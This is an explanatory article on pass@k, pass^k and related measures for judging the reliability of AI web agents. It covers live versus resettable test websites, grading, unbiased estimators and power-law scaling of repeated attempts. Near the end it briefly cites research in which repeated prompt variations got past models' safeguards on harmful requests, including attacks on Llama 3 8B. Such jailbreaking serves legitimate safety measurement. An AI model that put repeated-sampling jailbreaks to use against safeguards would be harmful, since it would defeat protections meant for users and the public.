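# Pass@k and the reliability of AI agents in unstable online environments

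## Agents, attempts and websites that change

Pass@k is the probability that an AI system succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in a test. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Some developers of web agents, which are AI systems that search and use websites, report pass@k. They argue that websites and search tools behave differently from one run to the next, so a single run may be a poor guide to an agent's ability.

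An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search or a click, and reads the result before choosing the next. An attempt is one run of the agent on one task, ending in a final answer or a stop. The agent carries nothing over from one attempt to the next.

### One attempt, step by step

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of questions for AI assistants. A sample question from its easiest level asks for the actual enrollment in a clinical trial on the bacterium H. pylori in acne patients, run from January to May 2018, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The correct answer is 90. A person would find the trial's page and copy the number.

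An agent does much the same in separate steps. WebDancer (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent built for questions of this kind, has three actions: search, visit and answer. Before each action, the model writes out some reasoning, called a thought. On the acne question, a run might begin with a search for "Helicobacter pylori acne clinical trial". The search tool returns ten titles with short extracts. The model picks one that looks like an official trial record and visits it, stating what information to look for. A second language model reads the page and sends back a summary of the evidence. If the summary describes an acne trial with the wrong dates, the agent might search again with "2018" added, open another record, find that the dates fit, and answer 90, which ends the attempt.

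In symbols, the agent's history before step t is a list of thoughts (τ), actions (a) and observations (o):

H_{t−1} = (τ_0, a_0, o_0, …, τ_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

and the next thought and action are a random sample that depends on that list:

(τ_t, a_t) ~ π(· | H_{t−1})

Here π stands for the model, which assigns probabilities to the possible continuations. The software samples from them, so the next move can vary. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely continuations; at zero it always picks the most likely word. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a research agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a temperature of 0.85 for its tests.

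Two attempts at the acne question can therefore diverge at the first query, with one query leading to the trial record and the other to a page of news articles about skin care. They can also diverge when the agent does the same thing both times. The search engine may rank the results differently, the record may load in one attempt and time out in the other, or the summarizing model may leave out the enrollment count. Every later choice depends on the whole history, so an early difference tends to last. An agent that has read about the wrong trial, for example, continues with that trial in its notes.

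Wrong turns also use up the steps an agent is allowed. The Alibaba agent may make at most 128 tool calls per task. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents on real websites, ends an attempt when the agent declares itself done, runs out of steps, or the browser environment fails. An attempt can therefore end before an agent on the right track has anything to submit.

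### Live websites and resettable copies

Evaluators run these attempts in either live or resettable environments. A live environment consists of real websites, search engines and online tools, which the evaluator does not control. A resettable environment is a copy or simulation that the evaluator can return to the same starting state before every attempt.

The discussion below draws on three test sets that use the live web. GAIA has 466 questions, each with one short correct answer. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) quotes one that asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, one of whom is an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom has a PhD. The answer is a text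 on the science of bread. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights.

The other two sets use copies. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working replicas of a shop, a discussion forum, a platform for software projects and a system for managing an online store. OSWorld goes beyond the browser. Its 369 tasks (the count given in *Agent S*, 2024) run on the Ubuntu operating system and involve office programs, email, image editing and several applications at once.

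Formally, the current state of a site in WebArena and the agent's action together determine the next state. Yang and colleagues, who work on live sites, instead treat the next state as a random sample, as they do the agent's action. On the live web, then, chance affects both the agent's action and the site's response at every step.

Some of the variation between attempts arises before the agent has seen any content. *WAREX* (2025), a tool for injecting faults into web tests, covers slow loading, connection timeouts and failures to look up a site's address. Its designers expect an agent to refresh the page and try again, as a person would. Bot checks are harder to get past this way. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), an audit and revision of the WebVoyager tasks, reports that Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary now intermittently show CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell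 people from programs, or deny access to visitors that look automated. An agent may therefore face a puzzle on one attempt but not on the next.

Even when a page loads, it may differ from one attempt to the next. Live sites rearrange their layouts, redirect visitors and cover the button the agent needs with pop-ups and floating advertisements. Akkil and colleagues note that pages also vary by location. The sports site ESPN may show or hide ice hockey on its front page depending on where the visitor is, and visitors from the European Union often have to deal with a cookie banner first. Two laboratories that run the same agent on the same task from different countries may therefore be testing it on what are in effect different tasks.

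Website content also changes. Flight prices move, and the answer to a task such as finding a locksmith who is open now depends on the time of day. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates. One involves a hotel stay in Bali in January 2024, which booking sites can no longer offer. An edit to a Wikipedia article can remove the sentence that a question depends on, so GAIA questions often include the date of the page version they refer to.

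Chen and colleagues point out that the difficulty of a question changes as people add, modify and remove web pages. They also note that commercial search services do not disclose their ranking methods and may change them without notice. Changes to the web can also make a test easier, since answers to test questions sometimes leak onto public websites where an agent can find them.

Some of these changes, such as timeouts and bot checks, come and go within minutes, whereas others, such as redesigns and deleted pages, build up over months. The slow changes make it hard to compare this year's scores with last year's. The fast ones matter more for pass@k, at least when the k attempts run close together. The Alibaba team dates all but one of its benchmark results to a single day in September 2025. Three attempts on one day could plausibly come out differently because of a timeout or a reshuffled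 list of search results, but a site redesign is an unlikely reason.

Testing agents on copies of websites removes nearly all of this variation. WebArena's sites run in containers, packages of software that start up identically each time, and scripts return them to what Zhou and colleagues call a "deterministic initial state". They avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes in content would hinder fair comparison. OSWorld gets the same effect with virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. A saved snapshot restores the machine for the next run (*OSWorld*, 2024).

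Resetting a website also undoes the agent's own changes. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) gives the example of an agent that edits a user's profile text; without a reset, the next agent would start on an altered site. Testers can't reset live websites, which limits the tasks that live tests can include. GAIA requires no action on a website beyond clicking, because posting comments or booking meetings on real sites could amount to spam, and WebVoyager leaves out sites that need a login. WebArena, whose sites can be reset, can include tasks such as placing an order or deleting a scammer's reviews. High scores on the live benchmarks are therefore mostly evidence that an agent can find information, and weaker evidence that it can make changes on a site.

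Copies, however, are simpler than the originals. Akkil and colleagues object that mock sites have a narrow range of designs and lack many of the real web's awkward date pickers, endless scrolling pages and embedded frames. Researchers have recently tried to close this gap by automating the copying. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 244 resettable sites from real web addresses without programming each one by hand.

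Some arrangements fall in between. BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of the BrowseComp questions but replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every agent searches the same material with a known search tool. The Alibaba team kept the live web but added a layer of software between the agent and its tools. This layer stores earlier results, repeats calls that time out and switches to a backup search service when the first one fails. The team's report calls its evaluation environment unstable, but the team used this layer in evaluation as well as in training, so the agent faced less instability than it would have without it.

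### Graders and rewards

After each attempt, a program, a person or another model grades whether the agent succeeded. For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues use a program that checks whether the agent's answer matches the correct one almost exactly. For WebArena tasks that change something on a site, the grader inspects the site itself, for example to check whether the shop's records now contain the order. OSWorld works similarly. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each OSWorld task consists of an instruction, a snapshot of the machine, and a script that inspects the machine's final state and returns a score.

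Open-ended tasks on live sites are hard to grade against a fixed answer. He et al. could list stable and complete correct answers for only 22.3 percent of the WebVoyager tasks. For the rest, they had people judge whether each attempt succeeded from its screenshots and actions, and they tested whether GPT-4V could do the same from the last few screenshots. Model graders have since become common even for tasks with short answers. The Alibaba team used GPT-4o to grade BrowseComp answers, and it also graded GAIA with a model instead of the original matching program. Two GAIA scores can therefore come from different graders as well as different agents.

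A success-or-failure score does not show why an agent failed. An agent that misread the trial record and one that never got past a CAPTCHA both score zero, unless the evaluators decide otherwise. Akkil and colleagues found that evaluators treat such cases inconsistently. The developers of two agents counted CAPTCHAs and server outages as failures, and most other developers did not report how they handled them.

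The same verdicts can be used to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. The Alibaba agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a sensible search that didn't lead to the correct answer received no credit. Training depends on how each attempt scored relative to the others at the same task. If all of them fail or all succeed, the scores don't distinguish good choices from bad, so the Alibaba team filtered out such tasks. Yang and colleagues train this way on live websites, with a model as the judge. Their software discards attempts that broke down for technical reasons, so that the agent doesn't learn from network faults.

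### What developers infer from several attempts

An evaluator who suspects that website problems spoiled some attempts can try to identify those attempts. The revised WebVoyager rules of Akkil and colleagues allow a retry when an outage or a CAPTCHA clearly caused the failure, but not when the agent reasoned badly or clicked on the wrong thing. Applying these rules requires someone to look at each failure.

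Pass@k requires no such inspection, because the evaluator repeats every task, whatever went wrong, and counts it as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Wu and colleagues used three attempts in their analysis of WebDancer, citing "the dynamic and complex nature of agent environments" and the small size of the test set. The Alibaba report uses nearly the same words. The team's agent found the right answer at least once in three attempts on 59.64 percent of the BrowseComp questions, and the team says its pass@3 results demonstrate "strong potential".

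Live websites are unstable, so a single run is a noisy measurement. Averaging several runs would be enough to deal with that noise. Scoring only the best run further assumes that the successful attempt shows what the agent can do and that the environment mainly caused the failures.

An agent may be marked correct in one attempt out of three for different reasons. It may have used a sound method each time and run into two outages. The web may have behaved identically in all three attempts, with the agent finding the right query once by luck. Or all three answers may have been wrong, and the grader accepted one by mistake. Pass@3 counts the question as solved in every case, but a steadier web would make the agent reliable only in the first. The difference grows with the length of the task, because a longer task requires more searches and clicks to go right within a single attempt. A high pass@k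 therefore does not by itself show that an agent will work reliably on longer tasks.

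## Succeeding once and succeeding every time: pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of completing a certain task in one attempt. It then fails three times in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and it succeeds at least once in three attempts with the remaining probability, 0.657. In general, for a task with single-attempt success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The rate p differs from task to task, so the pass@k of a benchmark is the mean of this quantity over its tasks.

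The chance that the same agent succeeds in all three attempts is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. This second measure goes by the name pass^k ("pass hat k"):

pass^k = p^k

The same agent can therefore score 66 percent or 3 percent on the same task, depending on whether the evaluator requires one success or three. Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, cautions that repeated runs can share conditions such as a prompt template or cached data.

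### From programs to agents

Pass@k comes from research on models that write computer programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. The system proposed many translations of each line and combined them into whole programs. Starting with the most probable combination, it compiled each program and ran it on a few public test cases, which pair an input with the correct output. It stopped at the first program that passed, and the problem counted as solved if that program also passed a set of hidden test cases. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the fraction of problems solved within a budget of B trials. The rate was 44.7 percent with 100 trials, compared with about 25 percent for the single most probable translation.

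Those trials were a guided search, so the formula above does not describe them. The system never tried the same program twice, and its better versions used the compiler's error messages to decide which line to change next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the modern form, with independent attempts, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Each problem describes a Python function and comes with unit tests, 7.7 on average, that check its output. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, 70.2 percent had at least one correct solution.

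For programs, one success among 100 samples can be nearly as useful as a success on the first, because a programmer who has the unit tests can run them on all 100 and keep a program that passes. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an "oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests." Researchers also adopted pass@k for web agents, which usually have no such oracle. The grader of a BrowseComp question has the correct answer, but a person who asks an agent a similar question three times may get three different answers and no sign of which is right.

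The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If a developer tunes the temperature separately for each k, the reported pass@1 and pass@100 come from two different configurations. More varied samples help when only one has to be correct. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats pass@k as a standard proxy for exploration, meaning how well a model's samples cover the possible routes to a solution.

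### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Nobody knows the true p for a task. An evaluator knows only that the agent made n attempts, of which c succeeded. The obvious approach is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. With three successes in ten attempts, this plug-in estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657. Chen and colleagues showed that such estimates are too low on average, and proposed this one instead:

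pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures. The other 85 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 85/120 = 0.708.

This works because any three of the ten attempts chosen in advance, say the second, fifth and ninth, are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^3. The same holds for each of the 120 possible triples, so the expected fraction of triples in which all three attempts fail is also (1 − p)^3. The estimate is therefore unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment approaches the true pass@3. The plug-in formula is equivalent to drawing three attempts with replacement, so the same failed attempt can appear two or three times in one triple. It therefore overestimates how often all three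 attempts fail, giving 34 percent when the share among triples of different attempts is 29 percent.

The unbiased estimate of 0.708 is preferable even though the plug-in estimate of 0.657 is exactly right for an agent whose success rate is 0.3, because the evaluator does not know the agent's rate. An agent with that rate would get exactly three successes in ten attempts only about a quarter of the time, so the two estimates have to be judged over all possible outcomes. Over those outcomes, the plug-in estimate averages 0.614, while the unbiased one averages 0.657. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate is still too low on average even when n is more than five times k. Because this shortfall shrinks as n grows, a laboratory that uses the plug-in formula can appear to have a better model merely by running more attempts.

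The simplest method is to run exactly k attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. This is also unbiased, but the result is noisy because each task contributes either 0 or 1. For a task with p = 0.3, the standard deviation of the pass@3 estimate is 0.47 with three attempts and 0.22 with ten. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 200 samples per problem and reported k only up to 100. Others have reported pass@k from fewer samples. *PythonSaga* (2024), a set of programming problems, notes that the developers of StarCoder, a code-writing model, used 200 samples for openly available models and 20 for models behind a paid interface.

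Agent runs are long and expensive, and developers of web agents often stop at three per task. The small number of runs matters less when there are more tasks. The Alibaba team's pass@3 of 59.64 percent covers 1,266 BrowseComp questions, so its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1.4 percentage points. The same score on 100 questions would have a standard error of almost 5 points.

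The estimator also goes wrong if an evaluator counts the wrong thing as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents, constructs a case in which software treats each unit test as an attempt. Two agents each make one attempt and fail, the first with a program that passes four of ten tests and the second with one that passes two of five. Their "pass@5" scores are 97.6 and 100 percent.

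### Requiring every attempt to succeed

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. In one of its tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves the most money. The agent talks to the customer, who is played by a language model, and can look up and change records in the shop's database. The agent passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the amounts of money the customer asked about. Every attempt starts with the same database and customer instructions, but the wording of the conversation varies.

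Yao and colleagues considered pass@k suitable for discovering solutions, as in programming with good tests. A company that serves thousands of customers with similar requests needs the agent to get it right each time. The unbiased estimate of pass^k follows the same logic as before:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in ten attempts, only one of the 120 possible triples is all successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.008. The plug-in formula gives 0.3^3 = 0.027. The plug-in estimate of pass^3 is too high on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 0.3, it averages 0.047, while the correct value is 0.027. Plug-in estimates therefore understate how often an agent succeeds at least once and overstate how often it succeeds every time, and both errors make the agent look more consistent than it is.

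When k is close to n, both unbiased estimates are close to useless for a single task, although their errors average out over many tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents with simulated users, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts. Its estimated pass@8 is 100 percent, since any eight of the ten attempts must include a success. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2 percent, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten attempts are too few to support that interpretation. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, the chance is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. The estimate would have been 20 percent with nine successes, 100 percent with ten, and zero with seven or fewer.

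The best agent in the original τ-bench tests in 2024, before much stronger models appeared, was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It completed 61 percent of the retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25 percent. If it had had a 61 percent chance of completing each task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent. Its actual score was far higher because it could do some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

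### Two agents with the same pass@1

An extreme example shows how much these differences between tasks matter. Agent A succeeds half the time on every task in a benchmark, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent.

| Attempts (k) | Agent A: pass@k | Agent A: pass^k | Agent B: pass@k | Agent B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
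| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A completes almost any task at least once in five attempts but almost never completes one five times in a row. Extra attempts make no difference to agent B's results. Any other agent with a pass@1 of 50 percent has a pass@5 between 50 and 97 percent and a pass^5 between 3 and 50 percent. Applying the formulas to a benchmark's average success rate is therefore a mistake, because it would give both agents a pass@5 of 97 percent and a pass^5 of 3 percent. The formulas have to be applied to each task separately and the results then averaged.

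Of these numbers, pass^k is the best measure of reliability. An office that gives an agent the same kind of job five times a day needs all five done properly, and agent A would manage that on only about 3 percent of days. Pass@k does not measure reliability, because agent A beats agent B on it by being inconsistent. Pass@1 is the right figure for someone who will use the agent once on a random task, and the two agents tie on it. Agent B has another advantage in practice, because its operator can learn which jobs it handles and give it only those. Agent A has no jobs it can be relied on to complete, but it would be the better choice if someone could easily recognize a correct result and retry after each failure.

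Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly match pass@k to the question "Can retries rescue the task?" and pass^k to "Is success consistently reproducible?" They add that no success rate covers everything people mean by reliability. It takes separate tests to measure how an agent copes with changed conditions and how much damage its failures do.

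The gap between the two measures also has a precise meaning. Subtracting one from the other for a single task gives

pass@k − pass^k = 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the probability that some of the k attempts succeed and others fail. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is one half. For k = 5, the gap is 94 percentage points for agent A and zero for agent B.

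Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, found a milder version of the same contrast in real agents. They ran 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks, which covered office workflows and professional consultations, and called pass@3 the capability ceiling and pass^3 the reliability floor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 82.9 percent on pass@3 but scored 67.8 and 57.8 percent on pass^3. Because each task had exactly three attempts, the gap between a model's two scores is the share of tasks it passed on some attempts but not all, which was 30 tasks for Claude and 50 for Gemini. The ten-point difference in pass^3 is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

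A bad agent can also have a small gap, and one that fails every time has none. In the same tests, the model Nemotron 3 Super passed 30.7 percent of tasks at least once and 5.5 percent every time. It and Gemini each had mixed results on 50 tasks, but Gemini reliably passed ten times as many. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, instead divides pass^3 by pass@1. This ratio is 1 for a fully consistent agent such as B and 0.25 for agent A. Both the gap and the ratio need to be reported with pass^k, because an agent that always passes two tasks in a hundred and always fails the rest has no gap and a ratio of 1.

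### Similar names for other measures

Several other scores come from repeated attempts, and their names do not always make clear what they measure. Avg@k, the mean success rate over k attempts, estimates pass@1. A larger k makes the estimate more precise without raising its expected value. An avg@3 of 50 percent therefore usually indicates a more reliable agent than a pass@3 of 50 percent, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

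Wu and colleagues report Cons@3 for WebDancer. A question earns one third of a point for each correct answer in three attempts, so Cons@3 is the same as avg@3. They plot it beside Pass@1 as a separate measure and discuss it as evidence of consistency. It cannot show consistency, because agents A and B would both have an expected Cons@3 of 50 percent. For one version of WebDancer on GAIA, Pass@3 was 58.25 percent and Cons@3 was 39.66 percent. Cons@3 is the better guide to what a user would get from a single attempt. Elsewhere in the literature, "cons@k" often stands for consensus, the accuracy of the answer that gets the most votes among k attempts.

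The phrase "best of three runs" is ambiguous in another way. The evaluator may take the best of three attempts on each task, which is pass@3, or run the whole benchmark three times and report the highest total. Evaluators sometimes label the second figure Pass@1 because each run makes only one attempt per task, but picking the highest total inflates it. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, agent A's best run of three would score about 54 percent on average, although its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@3 is 87.5 percent. Agent B would score 50 percent by any of these methods. To interpret a published score, a reader therefore needs to know how many attempts the agent made on each task and whether the evaluator averaged them, took the best on each task, or chose the best complete run.

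### How the choice of tasks adds uncertainty

Repeating the attempts reduces only one source of error. A benchmark is also a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a different score. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty of an average success rate into these two parts. With M tasks and N attempts at each,

variance of the average = (variance of p between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × N)

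More attempts shrink the second term but leave the first as it was. Only more tasks shrink both.

One simulated benchmark has 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each, and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.48. If the evaluator treats the 400 results as independent, the standard error is 0.025. The correct standard error, which accounts for there being only 20 tasks, is 0.073, almost three times as large. Even unlimited attempts at each task would only reduce it to about 0.071.

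The same reasoning applies to pass@k and pass^k. To find the standard error, the evaluator computes the estimate for each task, takes the standard deviation of those estimates across tasks, and divides it by the square root of the number of tasks. If agent B takes a test of 100 tasks, its pass@5 on those tasks is exactly 50 percent, because its results never vary. The figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points as an estimate of how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, and repeating the test will not reduce that error. The calculation assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the work in question, which no statistical formula can guarantee.

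For a fixed set of tasks, Milletarì and Kundu also derive exact formulas for the uncertainty that comes from the attempts. The formulas require the true p, so in practice evaluators substitute c/n. This substitution breaks down at the extremes. Ten failures in ten attempts give an estimated pass@k of zero with a standard error of zero, even though an agent with a 5 percent success rate would fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time.

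### The case against ranking models by pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank models. They object that it varies widely when attempts are few, especially when k is close to the number of attempts, so small chance differences can change the rankings. They add that its uncertainty has no simple formula, so evaluators have to estimate it by repeatedly resampling their data.

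Their Bayesian alternative starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate is before any attempts, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), c successes in n attempts give an estimated rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). For three successes in ten attempts, the estimate is 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Averaging over all the questions gives the model's score and a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Hariri and colleagues recommend declaring no winner between two models whose intervals overlap. The method also handles partial credit, and evaluators can include earlier results in the prior, such as those from a previous version of the model.

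To test the Bayesian method, researchers ran 11 language models 80 times each on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They checked how many attempts each method needed before its ranking of the models settled into the one obtained from all 80. On HMMT'25, the Bayesian method needed 44 attempts on average and pass@k needed about 70. On BrUMO'25, the Bayesian method needed 27 and pass@k needed 49. On the other two sets, pass@k often never reached the 80-attempt ranking.

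These results are weaker evidence against pass@k than they look, because the reference ranking ordered models by average accuracy. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, their method always ranks models in the same order as avg@N, the average accuracy over N attempts. The experiment therefore shows that average accuracy over a few attempts predicts average accuracy over 80 better than pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 does. But pass@k measures something else. Agents A and B would tie in the reference ranking, so a pass@5 ranking that put A first would count as an error, even though A is more likely to succeed at least once in five attempts. Some of the failures to converge may reflect real differences of this kind rather than noise.

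Milletarì and Kundu have now derived exact variances, which largely answers the complaint about uncertainty. A Bayesian can also still use pass@k. The same uniform prior, updated with three successes in ten attempts, gives an expected pass@3 of 0.67 and an expected pass^3 of 0.055. The prior matters much more when k is large and successes are rare. After ten failures in ten attempts, it implies a 90 percent chance of at least one success in the next 100, because it initially treats high success rates as no less likely than low ones. The unbiased estimator gives no figure in that case, because k cannot exceed the number of attempts made.

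Hariri and colleagues' advice to average the attempts and report an interval holds for anyone who wants to know which model is more accurate in a single attempt. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can succeed at least once in k attempts, or every time, should run the agent many more than k times on each task and publish the number of successes per task. Readers can then calculate pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, and see whether the agent is closer to A or to B.

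## Why success grows with the number of attempts

Agent A, which succeeds half the time on every task, has a pass@1 of 50 percent and a pass@10 of 99.9 percent, although it is no better on its tenth attempt than on its first. Pass@k cannot fall as k grows, because a task solved within three attempts is also solved within four. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, where p is above zero, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. This shrinks toward zero as k grows, so pass@k approaches 1. Even an agent that guesses at random among four possible answers has a pass@16 of 99 percent.

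The useful information in a pass@k curve is therefore how fast it rises and where it plateaus, not the fact that it rises. The curve plateaus when the remaining tasks fail on every attempt. A benchmark's curve usually rises much more slowly than agent A's, mainly because some tasks are far harder than others.

### Averaging over easy and hard tasks

On a single task, each further attempt multiplies the chance of having failed every time by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially, and quickly unless p is tiny. With p = 0.35, the chance of five failures in a row is 12 percent, and the chance of ten is about 1 percent.

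Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80 percent of the time on the rest. Its pass@1 is also 35 percent. After five attempts, however, 25 percent of the tasks remain unsolved. Nearly all of them belong to the harder group, since five failures in a row at p = 0.8 happen only about three times in ten thousand. From then on, each attempt solves only a fifth of the remaining tasks.

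Any benchmark whose tasks vary in difficulty has a lower pass@k, for every k above 1, than a benchmark with the same pass@1 and tasks of equal difficulty. "Hard" here means hard for a particular agent under a particular grader, and another agent might find the other group of tasks harder.

The tasks that most affect pass@k therefore change with k. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a paper on training methods, that models solve easy problems at low k and hard ones only at high k. Going from 16 to 32 attempts helps most with tasks whose p is about 0.04, because their chance of at least one success rises from 50 to 75 percent. It adds almost nothing for a task with p = 0.5, which the agent almost certainly solves within 16 attempts, and less than two percentage points for a task with p = 0.001.

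### When failures follow a power law

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. In many of their tests, the share of unsolved problems fell roughly as a power law, which means that

1 − pass@k ∝ k^(−b)

for some positive number b. Multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor then always divides the failures by a fixed factor. If b is 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the failures, whether that means going from 4 to 16 attempts or from 400 to 1,600.

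Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reproduced these curves by assuming that task difficulty follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The fitted exponents were around 0.35. At that exponent, halving the failures takes about seven times as many attempts, and cutting them to a tenth takes about 700 times as many.

Failures on each individual task fall exponentially with the number of attempts k, which is eventually faster than any power law, but the average failure rate across tasks can still follow a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly which mixtures of tasks produce this slower curve in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Let f(p) be the density of success rates p across tasks, essentially a smoothed histogram. They proved that the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) if and only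 if f(p) behaves like p^(b−1) when p is close to zero.

To see why, start with the average failure rate:

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p, and it is almost zero unless p is at most a few multiples of 1/k. Only the density near zero matters, and there f(p) ≈ c·p^(b−1) for some constant c. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, finish the derivation in one step by substituting z = kp:

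1 − pass@k ≈ c·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), a fixed number for a given b. Intuitively, the tasks still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with p below 1/k. If the density behaves like p^(b−1), the share of tasks with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, so the share below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues state the result for −log(pass@k) instead of 1 − pass@k, but the two are nearly equal at large k. When pass@k is 95 percent, for example, they are 0.051 and 0.050.

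The theorem also works in reverse, under mild assumptions about the smoothness of the density. If the curve follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero behaves like p^(b−1). If the hardest task in a benchmark had p = 0.01, the failure rate would fall at least as fast as 0.99^k, which eventually drops below any power law. If the density had a different exponent near zero, the curve would also have a different exponent. Without the smoothness assumptions, the curve still determines the share of tasks below each small value of p, but not the finer shape of the density.

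A small b therefore means many tasks are nearly impossible for the agent. It doesn't measure how well the agent does on the other tasks, because those affect only the early part of the curve.

One example is a benchmark whose task success probabilities p follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, written Beta(0.5, 0.5). The density is U-shaped, so many tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail. About 6 percent of the tasks have p below 1 percent, and another 6 percent have p above 99 percent. Near zero the density behaves like p^(−0.5), so b is 0.5, and the formula gives a failure rate of 1/√(πk) after k attempts. At k = 64 this is 7.05 percent, compared with an exact value of 7.04 percent. The table compares this benchmark with one on which every task has p = 0.5, and with a third discussed below.

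| Attempts (k) | Every task has p = 0.5 | p drawn from Beta(0.5, 0.5) | The same, but p = 0 for a fifth of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 94% | 73% | 58% |
| 16 | 99.998% | 86% | 69% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 93% | 74% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 96.5% | 77% |

In the middle column, each fourfold increase in k roughly halves the share of unsolved tasks, from 50 percent to 27, 14, 7 and 3.5 percent. The benchmark in the first column has the same pass@1, but after 16 attempts about one task in 65,000 remains unsolved.

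Schaeffer and colleagues checked their account against data from Pythia, a family of small language models, on 128 mathematics problems, and from well-known commercial and open models on 159 harmful requests. For the harmful requests, a "success" meant that some variation of the prompt got past the model's safeguards. In most cases, the success rates clustered near zero in the way the theorem requires. The team also found exponential decay on each problem, but this is weak evidence because the standard estimator of pass@k uses only the number of successes on a problem and produces a nearly exponential curve from almost any such number.

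The most persuasive evidence for the theorem comes from the harmful requests used to attack Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Failures in these attacks fell faster than a power law. All 159 requests succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so the data contained no group of nearly impossible requests. The theorem predicts no power law in this situation.

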